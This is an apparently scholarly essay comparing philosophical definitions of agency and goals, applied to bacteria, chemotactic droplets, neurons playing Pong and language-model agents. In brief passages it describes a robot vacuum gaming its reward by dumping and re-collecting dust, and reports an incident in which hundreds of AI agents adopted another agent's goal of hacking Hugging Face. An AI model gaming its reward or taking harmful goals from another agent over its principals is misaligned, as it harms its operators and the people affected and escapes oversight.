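Suppose a program playing a video game can either take one point and end the game, or open a door that earns nothing but leads to a prize worth ten points. In a method called Q-learning, the program estimates the long-run value of each action. After acting, it adjusts its estimate in the direction of this error:

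error = reward + γ × value of the best next action − current estimate

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9. Once the program has learned that taking the prize is worth ten points, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, if its current estimate is zero. With practice the estimate rises towards 9, and the program starts choosing the door over the single point because of what opening it leads to. AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

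In Butlin's view, a program trained in this way has a goal even after it has stopped learning, because its training still explains what it does. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition in Section 7, it usually would not count as having one. Butlin also holds that a program that merely learned to copy the moves of another program trained by reward is not an agent, even if the two behave identically.

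### Direction from a larger structure

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, look for the source of direction outside the thing that moves. A dung beetle takes its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it, and uses polarised light from the sky to keep to its course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view overhead, the beetles couldn't find their way from the pile.

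Babcock and McShea conclude that a larger structure surrounding the beetle, which they call a field, directs it. The beetle needs its nerves and muscles, but these contain no new information about which way to go. A rock falling down a well is also goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity directs it to the bottom. Babcock and McShea don't think a field, such as the sky above the beetle, needs to have intentions.

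Babcock and McShea distinguish being goal-directed from being an agent, which requires direction from within. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves away from the shore because the water carries them. Another swimmer leaves the shore to get away from noisy children. Babcock and McShea suggest that wanting peace and quiet is a large pattern of brain activity, which surrounds and directs the smaller centres that control the swimmer's muscles. The second swimmer is acting as an agent because this pattern and the centres it directs are both parts of the swimmer.

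A bacterium climbing a food gradient is partly under the gradient's control, so Babcock and McShea hold that it has less agency than one swimming aimlessly where there is no gradient. The aimless bacterium eventually starves, but they deny that more agency is always better and regard this as a virtue of their account.

A field may explain how an animal finds its way without explaining where it is trying to go. The same light can guide one insect towards a lamp and another away from it, and Babcock and McShea agree that we also need to know about an animal's internal mechanisms. Their account gives us even less reason to say that something has failed. If gravity directs a rock to the bottom of a well and the rock catches on a ledge, nothing has gone wrong for the rock, so we need some further reason to say that something has gone wrong for a falcon that misses its prey.

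### A copy, a salmon, a hunger strike and a vacuum cleaner

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living falcon. Philosophers usually imagine Swampman, a copy of a person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the intuition that Swampman's thoughts would be about things just as ours are. This intuition counts against theories like those of Millikan, Neander and Dretske. On a selected-effect account, the copied falcon's heart has no function, and its first hunt can't fail. On Dretske's account, the falcon can't act until it has learned something. Butlin accepts this kind of result and thinks a newly formed copy of an adult human wouldn't immediately be an agent.

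By contrast, the copy's heart keeps its body alive from the start, so the organisational account gives the heart a function as soon as the body begins to maintain it in return. Babcock and McShea would treat the copy like the original, because they consider only its structure. The problem isn't limited to far-fetched examples, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert also raise it for protocells and synthetic organisms. If the first cells that swam towards food were already seeking it, a history of selection for doing so can't have made food their goal.

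A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. Selection history easily explains this, since salmon that spawned left descendants. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive organs have no function for the individual organism, because they don't help maintain it. They suggest these organs may instead have a function in a larger system that lasts for generations, in which individuals maintain the lineage and the lineage produces new individuals. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to cover such functions.

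This preserves the function but makes it harder to say that spawning is the individual salmon's goal. It also brings the organisational account closer to the historical one, because it explains the salmon's reproductive organs by what its parents' organs did. Dretske's theory would apply to whatever the salmon has learned about its route, but not to an unlearned urge to spawn. For Babcock and McShea, the salmon's death makes no difference to whether it is directed upstream.

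A person who refuses food until a government releases a prisoner has an aim that harms their body but is clearly their own. If all norms come from metabolism, the hunger strike is a failure even if the government releases the prisoner. An enactivist could appeal to the self-sustaining habits described in Section 5, but a hunger strike isn't much like a habit.

Selection history doesn't directly provide this aim either, since our ancestors weren't selected for demanding this prisoner's release. But Millikan allows a trait to derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, so a chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a leaf even if no earlier chameleon had that exact pattern. The strike might similarly derive its purpose from a general human ability to form plans. Dretske can say more simply that the person has learned what hunger strikes can achieve. Babcock and McShea can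 say that the person's own wants direct their behaviour, whether or not the aim is harmful.

A robot vacuum cleaner removes dust for its maker's customers. It returns to its charger, but it isn't self-maintaining in the organisational sense, because it doesn't produce its own parts. Barandiaran argues that robots aren't a good starting point for understanding agency, since they depend on people for their design and continued existence. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work. Babcock and McShea allow non-living things to have some agency, so the robot could have some if its internal structures direct one another in the right way.

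On Dretske's theory, a robot has no goals of its own if an engineer programmed every response. Butlin's theory allows a robot to have a goal if it learned from rewards, even if its maker chose them. That goal may differ from the maker's purpose. For example, a robot that is rewarded for each gram of dust it collects might learn to empty its bag on the floor and collect the dust again. The maker would call this a failure, but the robot would be succeeding by the standard that shaped its behaviour. This is a reason to distinguish the robot's goal from the maker's, even though both originated with the maker. People also get aims from parents and employers, so a goal's outside origin doesn't show that it isn't the system's own.

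### Having a norm and representing one

A heart has a norm, because it can fail to pump, but it doesn't represent that norm. The person on hunger strike does represent one, since they can describe what would count as success. A system represents something in this sense if it has a state with content, meaning one that can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. The organisational account explains at most how a system can have a norm, because closure doesn't require a flame or a cell to represent anything.

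Selected-effect theorists disagree about what else selection history can explain. Millikan uses selection to explain how an inner state can represent something, such as a fly in front of a frog. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and later work, accept that selection can explain why a frog's behaviour is directed at flies, but deny that this gives the frog a state with content. In the frog's evolutionary past, flies were also food and small dark moving things, and selection favoured snapping at them however we describe them. So selection doesn't settle whether the frog represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing.

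On Hutto and Myin's view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has failed to do what its snapping is for, but it hasn't believed anything false. They think content arises only with social practices such as language. Hutto's earlier paper *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* opens with a related contrast that Hans-Georg Gadamer found in Aristotle, that animals can show one another what attracts or harms them, but only people can discuss what is useful and what is right.

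Dretske's bird represents the presence of red pellets, but not a standard that its pecking should meet. The video game program comes closer because it stores estimates of how much reward each action will bring. But it needn't represent what the reward is for, and Butlin says this account of goals isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Babcock and McShea's explanation of direction requires neither a norm nor a representation of one, although the brain activity they identify with a person's wants might represent what the person is trying to achieve.

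A system that represents its goal can recognise when the goal has been met and change its behaviour. If a court released the prisoner on the first day, the person on hunger strike could recognise that the aim had been met and start eating. A salmon has no comparable way to discover that its lineage is already secure and turn back downstream.

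## How the definitions classify borderline systems

Nearly every definition counts a person as an agent and excludes a marble. They disagree more about simple organisms and unusual machines, and experiments on some of these systems help show what the disagreements are about.

### Bacteria and their food

*E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the thin filaments attached to its surface. When they turn counter-clockwise, it swims in a fairly straight line, and when they turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing in a random direction. The bacterium compares the current concentration of a food chemical with that of a moment earlier and tumbles less if the concentration is rising, so it gradually drifts towards the food.

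*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) treats a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient as a standard example of an agent. But if fixed receptors control its swimming, it may swim the same way whether or not the sugar feeds it. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated chemotaxis (movement towards or away from chemicals) in bacteria whose metabolism controls their swimming without any receptors. Each bacterium absorbs a source of energy and a raw material and turns them into a catalyst, which speeds up the same reaction and gradually decays. The more catalyst a bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles on the spot, while a starving one wanders until it comes across food.

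When Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria over a square with one patch of food, the bacteria gathered around the patch. When a second kind of food was available everywhere, the bacteria had enough food to keep tumbling wherever they were, and the patch no longer attracted them. In another experiment, Egbert and colleagues used two patches with different foods. Halfway through, they added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from digesting one of the foods. The bacteria left the patch with that food but continued to gather at the other.

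Some real bacteria do the same. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the attraction to that chemical only. *E. coli* seems to use both mechanisms. Adler found that it isn't attracted to glycerol, which it can digest, but later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple versions of either mechanism fail to prolong survival in some situations, and that a simple switch between the two can be enough to combine them.

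The stricter reading of the enactive definition requires a bacterium's movement to depend on its metabolism, and these experiments show that we can test whether it does. They are weaker evidence that self-production matters. Egbert and colleagues point out that a simpler reaction, in which the catalyst doesn't help produce itself, would have led to much of the same behaviour. The bacterium only needs some internal chemical that reflects how well digestion is going and affects how it swims.

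The interpretive view also treats the two mechanisms differently. "It wants food" correctly predicts that the simulated bacteria will leave a patch they can't digest. It makes the wrong prediction about a bacterium whose receptors draw it to an indigestible chemical, and "it swims towards this chemical" predicts that bacterium's behavior better. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure doesn't distinguish the mechanisms, because a bacterium guided by either one has semantic information if losing track of the food would make it more likely to die.

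Under the causal definition, whether the simulated bacterium counts as an agent depends on which effects we change. It adapts when staying at a patch no longer feeds it. But if we reversed the catalyst's effect on the flagella, well-fed bacteria would run and starving ones would tumble. They would leave food and stay where there was none, like the thermostat in Section 7 that keeps chilling a cold room, and nothing in their metabolism would correct the mistake. Even the successful adaptation counts as a change of policy only if we describe the policy as a response to food, because the bacterium's response to the catalyst never changes.

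### Droplets that solve mazes

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues put droplets at the entrance of a maze with a source of acid at one of its exits. The droplets found the shortest path to the acid. According to the blog post *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), the channels were a millimetre wide and contained an alkaline solution. The oil droplets contained a weak acid, and differences in acidity created flows that propelled the droplets towards the exit, according to the press release *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010).

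A droplet can find the shortest route without comparing routes, because it only has to follow the steeper acid gradient. Suppose two routes connect the same junction to the exit, one 10 centimetres long and the other 20. The difference in acidity between the two ends is the same for both routes, so the gradient is twice as steep along the shorter one.

In *Droplets*, Hanczyc (2014) says these droplets need no chemical reaction to move and calls their movement "closest in kind to a ball rolling down a hill". They stop at the state of lowest energy and don't move without a gradient. Hanczyc contrasts them with a slime mould, which solves a maze by exploring many paths and then reinforcing the right one. The comparison with a ball seems right, and none of the four definitions gives much reason to call these droplets agents.

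Newer droplets are less like the ball because they produce the signal that guides them, so they come closer to meeting the enactive condition that a system modulate its own coupling. TU Darmstadt's *Autonomous navigation through the labyrinth* (2026) describes droplets that find the exit of a maze without a signal placed there. They release chemicals as they move, which build up near walls and dead ends and push the droplets towards open paths. In simulations, this worked in large mazes where following a source at the exit became unreliable. But "avoid blocked paths" describes their behaviour at least as well as "reach the exit", and reaching the exit does nothing to maintain them.

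Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, simulated another kind of droplet that moves because of a reaction on its surface. The reaction uses up a fuel and an alkaline ingredient and makes a product that changes the surface tension. This makes the surface flow, which carries the droplet towards wherever the reaction is fastest. The candidate for self-preservation is the combination of the reaction, the flow and the movement, which needs a constant supply of chemicals. Egbert argues that the droplet itself isn't self-preserving, since oil in water persists without help.

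Egbert first simulated a droplet that carried a fixed amount of fuel. It moved towards the alkaline ingredient, which sped up the reaction driving its movement, so the fuel ran out and the reaction ended sooner than if the droplet had stayed still.

Next, Egbert let the droplet absorb fuel from its surroundings and put the peak concentrations of fuel and alkaline ingredient three millimetres apart. The droplet moved back and forth, each time towards whichever chemical was limiting the reaction, and came to rest between the two peaks. When Egbert made fuel harder to absorb, the resting point moved closer to the fuel peak, although both peaks stayed where they were. This is good evidence that the movement responds to what the reaction needs and not just to a particular chemical.

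It isn't enough to meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, however, because the reaction can continue without the movement. When Egbert held a refuelling droplet still, its reaction slowed but didn't stop.

### Neurons connected to a video game

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which human and mouse brain cells were grown on a grid of electrodes and connected to a simplified version of Pong, a game in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. Some of the electrodes stimulated the cells according to where the ball was, and the cells' electrical activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable stimulus after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. This design was based on the free energy principle, which suggests that the cells should organise their activity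 to avoid unpredictable stimulation.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes, but not in the control conditions, and described the cells' activity as goal-directed. Much of the criticism was about the word "sentience". Kagan's group had defined it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but many people use it to mean the capacity to feel. Balci and colleagues objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), and the experimenters replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023).

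We can accept that the cells improved at Pong without accepting that word, because improvement doesn't show that they felt anything. Whether they were agents is a separate question. Kagan and colleagues later wrote that agency in their minimal sense does not necessarily confer moral status. Their hierarchy from Section 3 puts models of biological neural networks in the highest class, so cultured neurons could be agents but aren't necessarily.

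If the neurons had a goal, it might have been to hit the ball or to receive predictable stimulation. The two went together in the game, but an experimenter could separate them by giving predictable stimulation after misses and unpredictable stimulation after hits. If the neurons then learned to miss, hitting the ball was only a means to predictable stimulation. Unpredictable stimulation may also simply have kept disrupting the connections between the cells until they settled into a pattern that produced less of it. Even then, the causal definition could count the culture as an agent, because it depends on whether a system adapts to the effects of its actions, not on how it adapts.

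The enactive definition is harder to satisfy. Each cell maintains itself, but the laboratory supplies nutrients whether the paddle hits or misses, so playing well doesn't help keep the cells alive. An enactivist could look for patterns of activity that sustain themselves during the game, like the habits in Section 5, but improved scores alone don't show whether any exist.

### Language-model agents

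A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers turn it into what they call an agent by letting it use software tools, keep notes, make plans and check its own work. Barandiaran and Almendros explain how these additions work and then apply the three enactive conditions.

They conclude that a language model fails the individuality condition because people and other machines keep it in existence. They also find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware, but none of these is a product of its own activity. They hold that a model fails the normativity condition too, since its training objective comes from outside and it doesn't risk falling apart if it performs badly. As further evidence, they note that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise.

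Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which then responds to whatever text it has been given. But its output becomes part of that text, so an agent that writes itself a plan partly determines what it responds to next. They accept that this moves the agent closer to being the source of its activity.

The argument about unnoticed mistakes is the weakest of these. It fits a simple chatbot better than an agent that routinely checks its work, and they acknowledge that developers now build such checks into some models. They also thought it was too early to judge whether these systems could operate even "as if" they were agents. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI systems were succeeding about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. That progress matters a great deal to the interpretive view,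 but their argument about individuality doesn't depend on how well a model performs, because performing better doesn't make a model any more self-producing.

Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents. If we know that an agent is trying to book a flight, we can predict that it will try another airline if the first has no seats, without knowing the numbers inside its network. Levine also mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had supplied the goal. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the goal still came from outside each agent. As Section 9 explained, an outside origin isn't enough to disqualify a goal, so they would have to rely on their claim that a model has no self-maintaining identity for an adopted goal to serve.

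Miehling and colleagues base their graded account of agency on the causal definition and credit language models with some agency. In their early-2025 comparison, a language model adapts to its context but has learned only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a self-driving car models the effects of steering and braking. This comparison probably underrates current language-model agents, which can run a command, observe the result and try something else.

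Suppose we ask an agent to open the newest file in a folder, but secretly change the command that lists files so that the newest comes last instead of first. A script that always opens the first file will now open the oldest. A competent agent can check the dates, discover the change and open the last file. It then meets the causal definition in the same way as the learning controller in Section 7, as long as we don't treat the network's response to every possible text as a single policy.

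Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a person and a device together can meet the enactive conditions for agency because the person is alive, even though the combination isn't. On this view, a person and a language model working together might form an agent even if the model alone isn't one.

### The verdicts side by side

In this table, the informational test is whether scrambling a system's information would affect its survival, and the interpretive test is whether describing a system in terms of goals improves our predictions. "Published" means the named work gives the verdict or the finding behind it. "Inferred" means the verdict comes from applying the definition to the case.

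| System | Informational | Enactive | Interpretive | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, if it needs to find food (inferred) | Yes, its swimming helps maintain it (published: Barandiaran and Almendros) | Partly, predicts its drift but not each tumble (inferred) | Mixed, adapts to some changed effects at most (inferred) |
| Lagzi's maze droplet | No, doesn't need the exit to persist (inferred) | No, doesn't maintain itself by moving (inferred) | No, the gradient predicts as much (inferred) | No, couldn't correct a reversed response (inferred) |
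| Neurons playing Pong | No, the laboratory feeds them anyway (inferred) | No, hits don't sustain the cells (inferred) | Weakly, predicts improvement but not each move (inferred) | Probably, learning seems to depend on feedback (inferred) |
| Language-model agent | No, its files survive failure (inferred) | No, doesn't produce itself or its norms (published: Barandiaran and Almendros) | Yes, goals help predict its actions (published: Levine) | Yes, to a degree, since it adapts to context (published: Miehling and colleagues) |
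| Thermostat | No, survives a wrong reading (inferred) | No, heating the room doesn't maintain it (inferred) | Borderline, a simple rule works as well (published: Dennett) | No, its response is fixed (published: Kenton and colleagues) |
| Hurricane | Barely, lasts as well after a move to similar seas (published: Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | No, can't select between alternatives (published: Tomczyk) | No, physics predicts it better (inferred) | No, doesn't adapt to its effects (inferred) |

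The bacterium and the language-model agent have nearly opposite results. The bacterium does best on the two tests of survival, while the language-model agent does best on the two tests of flexible and predictable behaviour. Ranking both on a single scale from "less agent" to "more agent" would hide this difference.

### What experiments could settle

Some of the inferred verdicts are predictions that could be wrong. An experimenter could reverse the controls of the Pong paddle, so that activity that used to move it up moves it down. If the neurons' scores fell and then recovered, the neurons would have adapted to the new effects of their activity. If the scores never recovered, the "probably" in the table would be too favorable. Language-model agents need a similar test with many altered tools, since an agent might handle one change only because it had encountered something like it in training.

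To find out which mechanism a bacterium is using, we could remove the link between metabolism and movement by blocking its digestion of one food, then see whether it still swims towards that food, as researchers have done with *Azospirillum*. Enactivists who disagree about whether a species is an agent may simply expect different results from this experiment.

Scrambling a system's sensory input would show whether the information in it affects the system's survival, but the result can depend on arrangements outside the system. If a laboratory fed its neurons only after they hit the ball, information about the ball would help keep them alive. The neurons would then have semantic information they lacked before, even if the cells and their connections were the same at the start. Similarly, a language-model agent would gain semantic information if its operator began deleting agents that did poor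 work.

Someone who defines agency by semantic information could accept that these changes create agents. An enactivist would object that the feeding schedule or the operator, rather than the system's own organisation, has created the dependence. They could agree on how long each system would last under every arrangement and still disagree about whether the changes create agents.

The dispute over language models is also partly about what "goal" means. An enactivist could watch an agent work around every altered tool and still deny that finishing the task is its goal, because nothing about its own existence is at stake. A defender of the causal definition would say that finishing the task is its goal, because that goal explains why the agent changed its methods. More tests like this wouldn't settle the disagreement, since the enactivist uses "goal" for something that matters to the system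 and the defender of the causal definition uses it for an outcome that the system adjusts its actions to reach.
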